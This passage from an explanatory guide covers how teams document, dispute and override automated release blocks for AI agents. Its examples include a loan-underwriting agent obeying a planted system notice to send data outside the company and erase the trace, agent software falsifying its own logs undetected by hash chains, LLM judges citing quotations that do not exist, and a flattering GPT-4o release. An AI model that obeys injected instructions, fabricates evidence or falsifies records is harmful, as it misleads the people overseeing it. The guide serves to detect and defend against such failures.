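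Maiorano reports that the full gate let no severe failures through, but this is true by definition, because the gate's own rollback threshold defines which failures are severe. The study also reports that no promoted build led to a rollback in later evaluations, but the same gate made those evaluations. The assistant had not yet reached outside customers, so there were no complaints or losses to expose a false pass.

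The 70% line is too lenient for safety. With a pass threshold of 95%, the line falls at 66.5%, so the gate would hold a build that passed 70% of its safety tests instead of rejecting it. That build's 30% failure rate is six times the 5% that the threshold allows. It would be more sensible to set the line as a multiple of the permitted failure rate. For example, a team that allows 5% could reject a build outright at 10%.

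The three-way rule would also have changed all 36 promotions to holds. No evaluation had more than 133 tests, and most safety scores were between 96% and 98%. Even if every test had been a safety test, none of the promoted builds would have had an interval entirely at or above 95%. The builds may have been safe, but there were too few results to show that they met the standard the gate was meant to enforce.

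Maiorano also compared the gate's marks on single answers with assessments by two people and an LLM judge. Each reviewed 60 test cases, 20 that the gate had failed and 40 that it had passed, without seeing the gate's marks.

| Comparison | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Gate and LLM judge | 63.3% | 0.13 |
| Gate and first person | 66.7% | 0.17 |
| Gate and second person | 63.3% | 0.00 |
| First and second person | 83.3% | 0.36 |

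After kappa's correction for chance, the gate's verdicts showed almost no agreement with anyone else's. Maiorano attributes this to the gate and the judge checking different things. Of the gate's 20 failures, 16 were slow answers and four involved the wrong internal path. The judge read only the text and accepted 13 of the 20. This explanation is convincing for the slow answers, since a transcript doesn't show delays.

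The judge rejected nine of the 40 sampled answers that the gate had passed, for faults such as invented features, truncated replies and stock answers to specific questions. If the judge was right about all nine and the 40 were typical, the true task success rate would be about 76% instead of the reported 98%, which is below the gate's threshold of 80%. This estimate is rough because the sample is small and the judge makes mistakes too, but it is still a stronger reason for doubt than the low kappa.

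*How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (Maiorano, 2026) covers about three months of testing on the same assistant. By then the limit on response time had risen from 15 to 25 seconds, which the paper attributes to a larger bank of questions. In the first study, response times had already come within half a second of the old limit. The change may have been justified, but a limit can't block a release if it is raised when results approach it.

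The later study adds users simulated by a language model, who try to complete a task over several turns. A typical user asks which option scored best and then asks the assistant to apply it. In 23% of such scenarios, the assistant answered the question correctly but didn't carry out the action, a failure that a test of single questions would have missed.

Results on the original question bank did not predict results with the simulated users. In one set of tests run at the same time, the correlation between the two quality scores was 0.14. Maiorano also matched 21 simulated-user tests to the question-bank tests closest in time, and the correlation across these pairs was −0.46. He attributes this mostly to timing, because the question bank was getting harder while the team was fixing the faults that the simulated users had found.

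The simulated users completed their goals in 77% of 108 scenarios, and 70% of the conversations passed overall, exactly the required minimum. Wilson's formula gives a range of 61% to 78% for the true pass rate, so the three-way rule would return a hold. In practice, only the question bank can block a release automatically, and the results from the simulated users go to the people who make the final decision.

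Such evidence is scarce. Ge and colleagues found in their survey that controlled evaluations of agents are common, while studies of real engineering work or sustained operation are more limited. The studies of the four gates discussed here do not report what happened to customers after each decision, so they cannot show how often any gate makes a false block or a false pass in live use.

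## The written justification of a blocked release

Most of the people affected by a block did not watch the test. At the shop, the head of customer service wants to know why the new refund agent is late, and in six months a new engineer may want to know whether the same fault has come back. Both depend on the block record, the document in which the team explains why it blocked a candidate and gives the evidence. With a good record, they can open the evidence and retrace the decision without asking anyone who was there.

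Others can check the justification for a blocked release only if the team settled certain things before the test. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) lists four: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle the matter and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The claims "Our agent is safe" and "Our agent is unsafe" specify none of these, so nobody can check them.

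### A poor record and a filled one

If the gate reports the block only as "failed safety evaluation, score 0.88", a reader cannot tell which version failed, what the threshold was, or whether 0.88 is a pass rate or a judge's average score. If it is a pass rate, the reader also needs the number of runs. With 25 runs instead of 200, the confidence interval would be 70% to 96%, which includes the required 95%. The report includes no trace or contact, and the developers don't know what to fix. Some of the failures could also be harmless, so "safety" may be the wrong label.

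The shop's record could look like this instead (all details are invented):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Candidate | Refund agent 2.4, manifest 7c1e; baseline 2.3, manifest 52ab |
| Decision | Block, 12 October 2026 |
| Rule breached | Release rule 3, adopted 1 June 2026: at least 190 of 200 scenarios must pass |
| Score | 176 of 200 (88%); 95% interval 82.8% to 91.8% if the grading is correct |
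| Failing traces | 24, attached. Example: run 117, turn 3, agent paid $240 before staff approved it |
| Grader | LLM judge, version 5. Caught 80% of 50 labelled violations; wrongly flagged 5% of 100 labelled clean runs |
| Evidence against the block | Allowing for judge errors, the true pass rate could be 82% to 99%. The baseline passed only 184 scenarios |
| Not tested | Repeat runs, refunds split into smaller payments, two refunds at once on one order |
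| Decided by | Threshold check in code. Nobody has yet reviewed the 24 traces |
| What would lift the block | A changed candidate that passes at least 190 scenarios in a new full test, or a regrading of the stored traces that leaves at most ten failures |

### What each field is for

The manifest's identifier ties the result to one exact agent. The record should also identify the test, because a project can contain several. Confident AI's *Gating Red Teamed AI Agents with Governance Gates*, a vendor's guide to security testing before release, describes a gate that by default checks the latest completed assessment in a project, which may be an experiment. The guide therefore suggests marking some assessments as official and adding filters to exclude tests of older models or dummy versions.

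The adoption date shows whether the rule is older than the result. Without it, a reader can't rule out that somebody chose the 95% threshold after seeing the 88% result. A date typed into the record is weak evidence by itself, so the record should also link to the rule's version history.

A written justification should give the score's confidence interval. The gate that De Jesus describes records the measure, the average score and the threshold, which is better than the poor record above, but it omits the interval. Claude Sonnet failed with a score of 81.3% on 150 questions. If each answer was marked right or wrong, Wilson's formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 87%, so the run did not show that the model's true accuracy was below the 85% threshold.

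For each failing trace, the record should mark the decisive step, so that a reader doesn't have to search the whole run. *DeFA* (2026), a method for locating errors in agents' runs, uses a test that people can apply too. A step is decisive if a correct alternative was possible there and taking it would have turned the failure into a success. In the coat refund, that step is turn 3, where the agent could have asked for approval instead of paying.

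People may disagree about which turn caused a run to fail, especially in long runs. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that LLM judges can be unreliable at finding this turn, and that human labels are expensive and often ambiguous. The record should therefore name the person or model that marked the turn and link to the full trace.

The trace may also lack the decisive fact. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) notes that the text a judge reads may not fully capture an agent's effects on files or on a running system. If the case involves a refund, the team should attach the payment service's own record. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for deploying agents, also distinguishes an agent's account of an action from the authoritative record of its execution.

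The record should list the grader's error rates next to the score, with the number of labelled runs used to estimate them. Teams are more likely to leave the field for contrary evidence empty than any other, because the decision has already been made by the time somebody writes the record. In the shop's case, this field contains two serious objections. The grader's errors could account for the low score, and the baseline, which customers are using now, would fail the same rule. The field should also include disagreement among reviewers, as the decision record in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) does.

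A list of what the team did not test keeps readers from assuming that untested behavior passed. It should distinguish a test that nobody wrote from one that ran and produced no result, because the remedies differ. Confident AI's gate treats a missing assessment as a failure. That is a safe default, but the record should then give missing evidence as the reason for the block and not imply that the agent did something wrong.

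"Verified" or "reviewed" is too vague to show who decided to block a release. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends stating who the validator is, where the evidence came from, how separate the validator is from whoever acted, and what rule determines when to stop checking. For example, readers need to know if the engineer who wrote the new prompt also reviewed the traces.

### What would lift the block

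The written justification is easy to get wrong when a release candidate breaks several rules. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) scored 141,750 explanations that 20 language models wrote for denied requests, under seven sets of rules from access control and US benefit programmes. In one case, a family applying for public housing has too many assets and also owns a suitable home. Either fact alone disqualifies them, but the model's explanation mentions only the assets. The explanation is true, but a family that reduced its assets in response would be turned down again because it still owned the home.

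Among requests with several reasons for denial, 17,859 explanations fully covered at least one true reason. In 37% of them, no change to the facts they cited could have reversed the decision. The five frontier models did much better, and 92% to 99% of their explanations cited facts that could reverse the decision if changed. An LLM judge that checked only whether the reasons were correct approved nearly all the explanations, including the useless ones. When Arunkumar asked a strong judge whether acting on the explanation would work, it could distinguish the useful explanations from the useless ones.

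The study didn't include release gates, but a gate with several rules has the same structure. If the shop also blocked any candidate that made an unapproved payment above $100, 190 passes would not be enough while run 117 still failed. The record should therefore list every rule the candidate broke. The team can check the proposed remedy by running the gate's code on the changed results and seeing whether the decision changes.

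### Three claims that need different evidence

A block record can contain three claims that are easy to confuse: that the agent behaved a certain way in the test, that it would probably behave that way in use, and that the resulting harm would be unacceptable.

One trace can be enough to show that the agent did something in the test, if the evidence comes from the action itself. *EIO-Agents* (Bousetouane, 2026) proposes strict rules for assessing this evidence and software that applies them. An agent's tool call can prove what it did, but a malicious message from a user proves only that somebody tried to manipulate the agent. An LLM judge's opinion proves nothing by itself, even if several judges agree.

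In one of the software's examples, a loan-underwriting agent received a message containing a supposed system notice that told it to send an export to an outside email address and then delete the address from its notes. A tool call on turn 5 showed that the agent had acted on the notice, and it did so again in all five re-runs, so the software returned a block. This was the only one of the record's 12 findings that met the standard of proof.

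Under these rules, LLM judges can send a release to a person but can't block it alone. The drawback is that some harms, such as an invented medical fact, may be detectable only by reading the trace, and the gate's decision must then wait for a person to read it. Bousetouane works for the company that maintains the software. The examples show how the rules work but don't measure how often they lead to the right decision.

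Missing evidence can make even a claim about the test impossible to settle. In an example Zhao constructed, a policy requires a person to approve every outgoing email with an attachment, but the server has lost its approval log for the hour when one such email was sent. Zhao leaves undecided whether that email broke the policy, because someone may have approved it, and reports the lost log as a separate fault.

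The team needs repeated runs and realistic scenarios to show that the agent would probably do the same in use. In another of Bousetouane's examples, an exam-grading agent obeyed a planted instruction once, but in none of five re-runs. The software kept the incident on file and flagged it for human review. This was reasonable, because five clean re-runs rule out only failure rates above about 45%.

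More runs of the same kind don't show that a result will carry over to a new setting. Zhao tested a set of rules that flags agents with more permissions than their task needs, using 1,187 configurations from six sources. The rules' F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false alarms, was 0.41 on one source and 0.96 on another. The shop's 88% could also shift between invented and real customers, so a claim about real-world use should cite live evidence, such as results from a staged rollout, if there is any.

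The claim that a harm would be unacceptable needs an estimate of the damage, and then a decision by somebody with the authority to make it. A trace can't establish this. Suppose the shop handles 1,000 refunds above $100 each month and the agent pays 5% of them before approval. If staff would have refused one in ten of those 50, and the average amount is $250, the shop loses $1,250 a month. The owner might accept that loss for faster service. The same failure rate could be intolerable in an agent that discloses customers' addresses. The record should give the estimate and name the person who judged the harm unacceptable, or cite an existing rule that settles the question.

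### Explanations written by a language model

A language model can turn 24 long traces into a clear one-page record, but the record may cite evidence that does not exist. In Bousetouane's loan-underwriting example, a panel of LLM judges made 184 decisions, and 43 of them rested only on a quotation that appeared in none of the sources for that turn. Six more relied only on the user's message, which can't show what the agent did.

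In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the problem on a larger set of runs by coding agents. Three language models read the records, identified the fault in each run and quoted passages to support their answers. They named the right fault in 74% to 91% of runs, but 4% to 15% of their quotations, depending on the model, were not in the records. The models also labelled which quotations rested on something other than the agent's own words, and they overstated that share by 18 to 55 percentage points. A correct verdict therefore does not guarantee that the evidence cited for it is sound.

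Irrelevant information can also influence an explanation. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) asked LLM judges to compare pairs of summaries, one by a language model and one by an older program. They kept the texts the same but showed the judges correct labels, swapped labels or a meaningless badge of quality. The judges' explanations shifted with the labels, but less so when a judge first had to write notes with cited passages, could not change them afterwards, and scored the summaries from the notes alone. The experiment used summaries, not agent traces, but the shop can easily guard against the same effect by not telling its judge which traces come from the candidate.

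A program can check that every quotation in a record occurs in the turn it cites. This catches invented quotations but not real ones that the model has misread, so a person still has to open the traces behind the main reasons. Bousetouane's software fills in 36 fixed templates with values from the evidence instead of writing free prose. This lets software check every sentence, though the text is dull to read.

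### Protecting the record

Someone who wants the release to go ahead may be tempted to change the record. A content hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file, reveals such changes because editing even one character produces a different hash. The shop can store the hashes of the manifest and each trace in the block record. Bousetouane's software also recalculates the decision from the stored evidence. When the recommendation in a demonstration copy was changed from block to pass, three separate checks failed.

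A hash does not protect a file from someone who can replace both the file and the hash. A digital signature helps, because only the holder of a secret key can produce it, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Append-only storage accepts new entries but no edits or deletions. Each entry often includes the hash of the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks every later link in the chain. Whoever controls the whole chain could still rebuild it, so Zhao recommends giving another party a checkpoint, such as a recent hash.

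These measures achieve little if the people who build the agent also control the keys and the storage. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) describes a deployment that needs signed statements from three separate systems, one each for tests, code review and security scanning. Each statement applies to one request and expires, so nobody can reuse an old pass for a new version. At the shop, developers should be able to read the block record and add comments, but not edit it. If the record contains a mistake, the team should add a correction and leave the original entry in place.

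### What a signature does not prove

A signature shows who signed a record and that nobody has changed it since, but the record may have been false from the start. Dai and colleagues had the software that runs a coding agent falsify its records as it wrote them. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The hash chain still verified in all 28 runs.

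Records can also be incomplete without any dishonesty. SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents, failed to record tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with one model. When the model sent several calls at once, or one with an invalid argument, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. None of the 16 agent frameworks examined keeps a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

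The researchers' remedy is a second record, which a separate process writes as messages pass between the agent's software and the model, and as the software starts programs or changes files. In a test whose rules they had fixed in advance, comparing the two records exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. On an earlier set, the comparison wrongly flagged 37 of 115 clean records because the researchers had named too few exceptions beforehand. A team would probably have to adjust such a check to its own software before relying on it.

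The shop can check the trace against two sets of records that the agent's developers don't control. The payment service records each refund, and the approval system records each approval. If the payment service lists four refunds in a run and the trace shows three, the trace is missing a refund, even if its signature is valid.

Special hardware can give stronger evidence that a particular test ran on a particular model. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses a trusted execution environment, an encrypted, isolated area of a computer that even its operator can't tamper with in normal use. The developer loads the model and the auditor loads the test, and neither has to show its files to the other. The hardware then signs a statement linking the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data to the score, and publishes it in a public log.

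The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on three benchmarks with 500 prompts each. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 cost on an ordinary graphics chip. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches its price for an ordinary processor without the protected environment. Schnabl and colleagues expect that graphics chips with the same protection could reduce the overhead to about five times.

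Users must still trust the hardware's manufacturer, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that attackers with unsupervised physical access to a chip may defeat the protection. The shop could not use the method on its own because it rents its model and has no access to the weights. The prototype also tested single prompts, but a refund agent depends on tools that run on other computers.

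Even a perfect attestation can prove that a particular model scored 88% on a particular set of scenarios, but not that the scenarios resemble real requests, that the judge marked them correctly or that 95% is a sensible threshold.

### Why releases need the same record

Teams usually explain a block because somebody complains, while nobody asks for reasons when a release goes ahead. Yet a release needs more evidence than a block. Zhao shows this for claims that every action followed a policy. One authenticated violation disproves such a claim, but proving it requires evidence that the records include every action and that each one complied. A 95% threshold is less demanding, but a few good runs still can't show that an agent meets it.

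If only blocks need a written justification, releasing becomes the easier choice for reviewers, and the team loses its best chance of finding false passes. Maiorano rechecked passed answers with a second judge, which is possible only when the gate keeps a record of them.

Confident AI's gate records which assessment it checked on every run, pass or fail, so a reviewer can see when an agent keeps passing on an old test. Recording every run adds little work when software fills in most of the fields. In a release record, the last field states what would make the team withdraw the agent, such as a second unapproved payment in a week, instead of what would lift the block. The record still lists the failing traces, because an agent that passes 192 of 200 scenarios has failed eight, and support staff should know which ones before customers run into them.

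## Contesting and overriding a verdict

The team that built the refund agent wants the shop to lift the block. From the block record, the team can argue that the LLM judge makes mistakes and that the baseline passed only 184 of the same 200 scenarios. The customer-service department adds that the new version is faster and worth having despite its faults.

If the judge misread some runs, the verdict may be wrong, and the shop should issue a correction. If the verdict is right but the shop wants to release the new version anyway, it needs a waiver, which is a recorded, time-limited permission to release even though the block stands.

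### What the dispute is about

| Objection | Example | What settles it | Possible outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gate tested the wrong version | The test ran on the fallback prompt | The manifests of the test and the candidate | Correction: discard the result and test the right version |
| A grader misjudged a run | The judge overlooked an approval | The trace and the existing criteria | Correction: change the mark and recompute |
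| A scenario is unrealistic | A customer requests 40 refunds in one conversation | Records of real requests | Rule change for later candidates |
| The threshold is wrong | Staff themselves get only 93% of refunds right | Estimates of harm and of the alternatives | Rule change for later candidates |
| The risk is real but worth taking | Customers would get answers much sooner | A decision by whoever answers for the damage | Waiver |

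A correction leaves the standard unchanged. The shop still requires approval before every refund above $100, and the only questions are whether the right agent took the test and whether it obtained that approval.

An objection to a scenario or a threshold is an objection to the standard. The shop should change its standard only for later candidates, because people look for flaws in the scenarios that their agent failed. Suppose 20 of the 200 scenarios are unrealistic, and the refund agent passed 15 of them. The team will ask to remove the five that the agent failed, which raises the score from 88% to 90.3% (176 of 195). Removing all 20 would give 89.4% (161 of 180), but nobody on the team has a reason to look for the other 15. Thresholds have the same problem, because once everybody knows that the agent scored 88%, somebody will find a good argument for requiring only 85%.

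The blocked version can still benefit from a new rule by returning as a later candidate and taking the full test again, together with the baseline.

Misgraded runs and bad scenarios are easy to confuse because both produce failures the agent did not deserve. Reviewers can tell them apart by checking the written criteria. If the criteria require an approval and the judge overlooked one in the run, the grade is wrong. If the criteria require the agent to offer a return label that the refund policy doesn't mention, the agent did fail the scenario as written, but the scenario needs to be fixed.

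Confusing these outcomes hides risk, most often when a waiver is recorded as a correction. Suppose a manager asks the reviewers to pass every run in which staff approved the refund after the payment, because they did approve it in the end. The score rises, and the record shows that the agent met the standard. Support staff get no warning about late approvals, no expiry date triggers another review, and graders may apply the same leniency to the next candidate. A waiver would release the same agent, but everyone would know about its faults.

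The opposite mistake is to waive a block that rested on misgraded runs. Nobody then repairs the judge, and it will misgrade the next candidate in the same way.

### A procedure for reviewing a block

1. Freeze the evidence. Copy the manifest, traces, marks and release rule to a place where neither side can edit them.
2. State the objection in writing: what is wrong, in which runs, and what outcome the team wants.
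3. Have two reviewers read the traces without knowing the verdict.
4. Recompute the decision with the rule that was in force on the day of the test.
5. Let someone outside the product team decide and give written reasons.
6. Record any dissent in the block record, under the dissenter's name.
7. If the outcome is a waiver, set the date on which it ends.

Reviewers who receive only failed runs know the judge's verdict before reading them. The team therefore has to mix failed and passed runs, remove the judge's marks and shuffle the order. Adding some baseline traces also keeps reviewers from knowing which version they are reading. If the two reviewers disagree about a trace, a third person reads it.

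The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers a detailed model for written objections. FDA's *Formal Dispute Resolution* (2017, with a later edition in 2019) describes how a drug company can contest a scientific decision about its own product. The company states each issue, the steps it has already taken, the solution it proposes and the documents it relies on. It must first ask the office that made the decision to reconsider. If that fails, it can appeal to the next level of management, and then to the level above.

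Each appeal is based on the file that the original decider saw. A new analysis of old data counts as new information because it might have changed the original decision, so the company has to submit it to the original office first. At the shop, a fresh reading of the traces would be a new analysis, so the person who runs the gate should see it before the team appeals to a director. Otherwise, the director would have to settle a question that the traces could answer.

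The comparison with the FDA fails in two ways. A drug company and the FDA are separate organisations, whereas the shop's decider and its product team have the same employer and perhaps the same boss. The FDA also generally accepts these appeals only from applicants, so a company can get a refusal overturned, but a patient who thinks the agency should have refused a drug has little recourse. A release gate needs to allow appeals against approvals as well as refusals, so a support worker who believes the shop released a bad agent should be able to use the same seven steps.

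*Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023), from the US space agency NASA, defines formal dissent as a substantive disagreement with a decision that an individual considers contrary to the agency's interests and important enough for higher management to review. A dissent can go up level by level to the head of the agency. Specialists in engineering, safety and health, whom NASA calls technical authorities, guide it through the process, and nobody may punish the dissenter for raising it. NASA's rules for managing space flight projects include a section on handling such cases.

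A small software company has no such specialists and few levels of management. It also releases software far more often than NASA launches spacecraft, so it can't give every disagreement a hearing. But it can easily copy the practice of putting dissent in writing. If a reviewer thinks the agent will mislead customers and the decider disagrees, her reasons stay in the record, and the company can check them against what later happens.

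US bank supervisors offer a useful test for choosing who should decide a dispute. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, recommends that banks subject their models to "effective challenge". The challengers need the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get changes made. One person may not have all three. The shop's finance director has independence and standing but may never have read a trace, while an engineer from another team could read the traces but not stop a release. The shop can therefore have the engineer review and the director decide.

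That guidance covers statistical models, such as those that estimate credit losses, and a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, so the bank gate that De Jesus describes would fall outside it. Banks must decide how to control such systems, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies plan to ask for information on AI models, including agents.

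### The refund dispute

In this invented dispute, the refund team objects that the judge misgraded some runs and asks reviewers to reread the 24 failures. The reviewers find nine mistakes. In each, staff had approved the refund, but the judge missed the approval because it came many turns before the payment. Correcting these grades raises the score to 185.

The decider then has reviewers read all 200 runs. Among the 176 that passed, they find four in which the agent asked for approval only after paying, as it did with the coat. The judge had detected both events but missed their order. The score falls to 181.

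| Reading | Passes | 95% interval | Shop's rule (190 passes) | Three-way rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's marks | 176 of 200 | 82.8% to 91.8% | Block | Block |
| After rereading the 24 failures | 185 of 200 | 88.0% to 95.4% | Block | Hold |
| After rereading all 200 runs | 181 of 200 | 85.6% to 93.8% | Block | Block |

At 185 passes, the team could argue for Bhardwaj's three-way rule, under which the gate holds a candidate whose interval includes the threshold. That would turn the block into a hold. But the shop had already adopted the simple count of 190, and switching mid-dispute would change the rule to benefit one candidate. After the full reading, the choice of rule no longer matters.

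Rereading only an agent's failed runs can raise its score but never lower it. Medical statisticians have studied a related practice called discrepant resolution. When a new diagnostic test disagreed with an established but imperfect one, researchers used a third test on only the cases in dispute. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999) point out that this does not automatically remove the bias, and that it is sounder to also retest at least some of the cases on which the two tests agreed. FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* includes a worked example of the problems. The bias can be worse in a release dispute, because the people who choose which runs to reread may want a particular result.

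At five minutes a trace, each reviewer needs two hours to read 24 traces and almost 17 hours to read all 200. Reading a random sample of the passes is faster but may miss rare mistakes. If four of the 176 passes were wrong, a sample of 50 would miss all four about a quarter of the time. Two days of reading is reasonable for a dispute that could put an agent in charge of customers' money.

The new marks are consistent with the judge's measured error rates, which implied about 15 real failures among the 24 flagged runs and four among the rest. Two people have now read every run, which answers the objection that the judge's errors could account for the low score. The remaining uncertainty comes from testing only 200 scenarios and from any mistakes that both reviewers made.

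The comparison with the baseline also changes. The judge flagged 16 of the baseline's 200 runs. If it errs as often on the baseline as on the candidate, only about eight of those were real failures, and the baseline's true pass rate is about 96%, not the recorded 92%. The candidate would then trail by 11 scenarios instead of the eight suggested by the raw scores. To confirm this, the reviewers would have to read the baseline's traces too. Comparing a candidate regraded by people with a baseline marked only by the judge would be unfair.

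The release stays blocked, and the shop adds the corrected score to the record. Of the 19 real failures, 11 are payments without prior approval, and most of the other eight are false statements to customers.

### Retrying until a pass

A team that has lost a dispute may be tempted to rerun the gate until the agent passes. Suppose the gate requires a 95% pass rate, or 190 of 200 scenarios, and the agent's true rate is just over 93%. The agent still has about a 20% chance of passing each run by luck. The chance of at least one pass is 67% in five independent runs (1 − 0.8⁵) and 89% in ten. If the team keeps only the last result, the record won't show the earlier failures.

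Rerunning only the failed scenarios is faster still. Suppose an agent handles each scenario correctly 90% of the time. It will fail about 20 of 200 scenarios, then pass about 18 of those on a second try. This raises its score to about 99%, even though the agent has not improved.

Drug makers can also be tempted to repeat a failed laboratory test until the batch passes. FDA inspectors have found firms that did this and ignored the failures, which the agency calls "testing into compliance". Under FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), a firm must set the maximum number of retests in advance and report every result. It may discard a failed result only if it finds and documents a laboratory event that can reasonably explain the failure. The duty to investigate before retesting dates to a 1993 court decision against Barr Laboratories,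 according to the regulatory society RAPS.

Under the same guidance, analysts who make an obvious error, such as spilling a sample, should record it at once and not finish the test just to see the result. Similarly, if the payment service in the shop's test environment crashes halfway through, the team should stop and discard those runs immediately. If the team waits for the score, it will be tempted to discard the runs only when the score is bad.

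Averaging a failed test with its retests does not resolve the failure. FDA gives two examples for a drug that must contain 90% to 110% of the labelled dose. Results of 89%, 90% and 91% average 90%, which is within the range, but the two retests tend to confirm the first, failing result. Results of 80%, 85% and 105% have the same average but are so scattered that they may not be reliable. If an agent scores 99% in one test and 85% in the next, the team should find out what changed between them before averaging the scores.

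The comparison with drugs fails when it comes to retesting. FDA describes a case in which a firm might release a batch although it can't explain a failed result. The first result was 89.5%, seven retests gave between 98.8% and 99.1%, and a full investigation found nothing wrong with the batch. That makes sense because a well-mixed sample has one true strength, so seven results near 99% suggest that the first measurement was wrong. An agent, however, can act differently from run to run. If it pays without approval once and then behaves correctly seven times, the first run still shows that it sometimes pays without approval. FDA makes a similar distinction for tests of how much tablets vary within a batch, where an odd result may be an accurate reading of an uneven product.

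A gate can allow more runs without rewarding luck if the team sets the number of runs beforehand and counts all of them. After five tests of 200 runs each, the agent in the first example would have passed about 932 of 1,000 runs, which is clearly below 95%.

A team can also retry by changing one word of the prompt and submitting the result as a new candidate. The shop should therefore log every submission and ask the team which failures each change is meant to fix.

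### The burden of proof

If the evidence remains unclear, the decision depends on which side has the burden of proof. The shop could release the agent unless the gate's owner shows that it fails the standard, or hold it back until the product team shows that it passes. With an interval of 88.0% to 95.4%, neither side could prove its case, so the shop would release the agent only under the first rule.

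The product team should usually bear the burden of proof. It built the agent, can pay for more runs, and gains from the release, while the customers who would suffer from a false pass have no part in the dispute. But the team must be able to meet that burden if its agent is good. The three-way rule often holds good agents when there are only 200 runs, so an organization that uses it should budget for more.

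To dispute a single run, the team should have to identify an error in how that run was scored, once the gate's owner has produced the trace and the criterion it breached. The general objection that LLM judges make mistakes isn't enough, because it applies to every run and would overturn every block. The FDA takes a similar position on failed drug tests. A firm may not attribute a failure to laboratory error unless an investigation clearly establishes that cause, and if the investigation is inconclusive, the failed result still counts in full. If reviewers can't agree on a run, they can compute the score with the run counted as a pass and then as a fail, since the decision will often be the same.

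The candidate should stay blocked during the dispute. Customers still have the baseline, and the shop loses little by releasing the new version a week later, whereas a refund that the agent paid by mistake may be impossible to recover. The case for blocking is weaker if the baseline is dangerous, for instance because it has a security hole that the candidate closes. The team can then add the fix to the baseline and test that small change separately, or release the candidate with restrictions. The Federal Reserve guidance accepts that an urgent business need may force a bank to use a model before it has finished checking it, and recommends limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

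If a release stays blocked until the dispute is resolved, the gate's owner has a reason to be slow, so the review needs a deadline. The FDA aims to respond to most appeals within 30 days, though the response may be interim, such as a request for more information. If the agency misses the deadline, it should explain why and give a new date. A month is too long for an agent that changes every week, but five working days would be enough for the refund dispute.

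The safest response to a failed check is different after release, because the agent is already serving customers. Fetch Rewards plans its response according to the kind of failure. If a safety score falls below its floor, the company reduces the affected agent's share of traffic to zero and alerts the on-call engineer. It chose this over a rollback because it can easily turn the agent back on if the judge was wrong. If only a quality score falls, the team gets a message and investigates within 24 hours, because a small loss of quality doesn't justify waking someone at night.

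The company acts before anyone has settled whether the judge was right, which is sensible when the action is easy to undo. It also has a procedure for restoring the previous version of a faulty judge or threshold within 15 minutes, without redeploying the agent. The automatic reduction still depended on an unfinished component when the guide was written, so a person had to make it by hand. Some effects are also harder to reverse. When a shop switches off a refund agent, the agent has already paid some refunds, and somebody has to serve the customers who were talking to it.

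### Strict gates and ignored gates

The argument for a strict gate is that a negotiable verdict will often go to the side with a deadline. A release has a date, a sponsor and waiting customers, while the harm from a false pass is still only a possibility. In 2025, for example, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, although some of its expert testers had doubts. Adopting a rule before they know the score protects people from being swayed by arguments they later make for releasing anyway.

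The argument against a gate that often blocks good candidates is that people stop believing it. Suppose 20 of 200 candidates fail the standard, and the gate blocks 18 of them. If it also blocks 15% of the 180 good candidates, that adds 27 false blocks, and 60% of all blocks are false. A developer who assumes that a block is a mistake will usually be right, but a company that overrides every block will also release the 18 bad candidates. If the gate blocks only 5% of good candidates, a third of its blocks are false.

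Hospitals have studied this problem for decades, because prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, doses and dangerous drug combinations. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies. Clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts, most commonly because they intended to monitor the patient or because the patient had tolerated the drug before. Depending on the study, expert reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. All five studies that looked at harm found more adverse drug events after inappropriate overrides.

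A high override rate alone does not show whether the alerts or the overrides are at fault. In an outpatient study by Nanji and colleagues, which the review includes, clinicians overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about doses for patients with weak kidneys. Reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney-dose overrides.

Habit is a likely cause of overrides. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how repeated false alarms can lead clinicians to override alerts automatically and miss the ones that could prevent harm. A company therefore needs to read some of its overrides as well as count them.

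The hospital figures cannot predict how often software teams will override a gate. A doctor can dismiss an alert alone, in a second, many times a day, whereas a developer who wants to release a blocked agent usually needs someone else's permission. Some gates, such as Maiorano's, also rarely block anything. The hospital figures apply best to gates that run on every small change and let the developer click past a warning.

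Developers who can't override a gate may avoid it instead. Kovrr, which sells software for governing agents, argues in its post *Who Signs Off Before the Agent Ships* (2026) that a six-week approval process leads teams to build agents without submitting them, under names such as "script" or "automation". The post gives no figures on how often this happens, but a slow process does give teams a reason to do it, and an agent that nobody submitted has no block record. Kovrr recommends a one-day check for most agents and a full review for those that can take irreversible actions or affect people outside the company.

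A gate can be both strict and trusted if only a few reliable checks, such as the coded rule for unapproved payments, can block a release, and the company makes those blocks very hard to override.

### When a waiver is right

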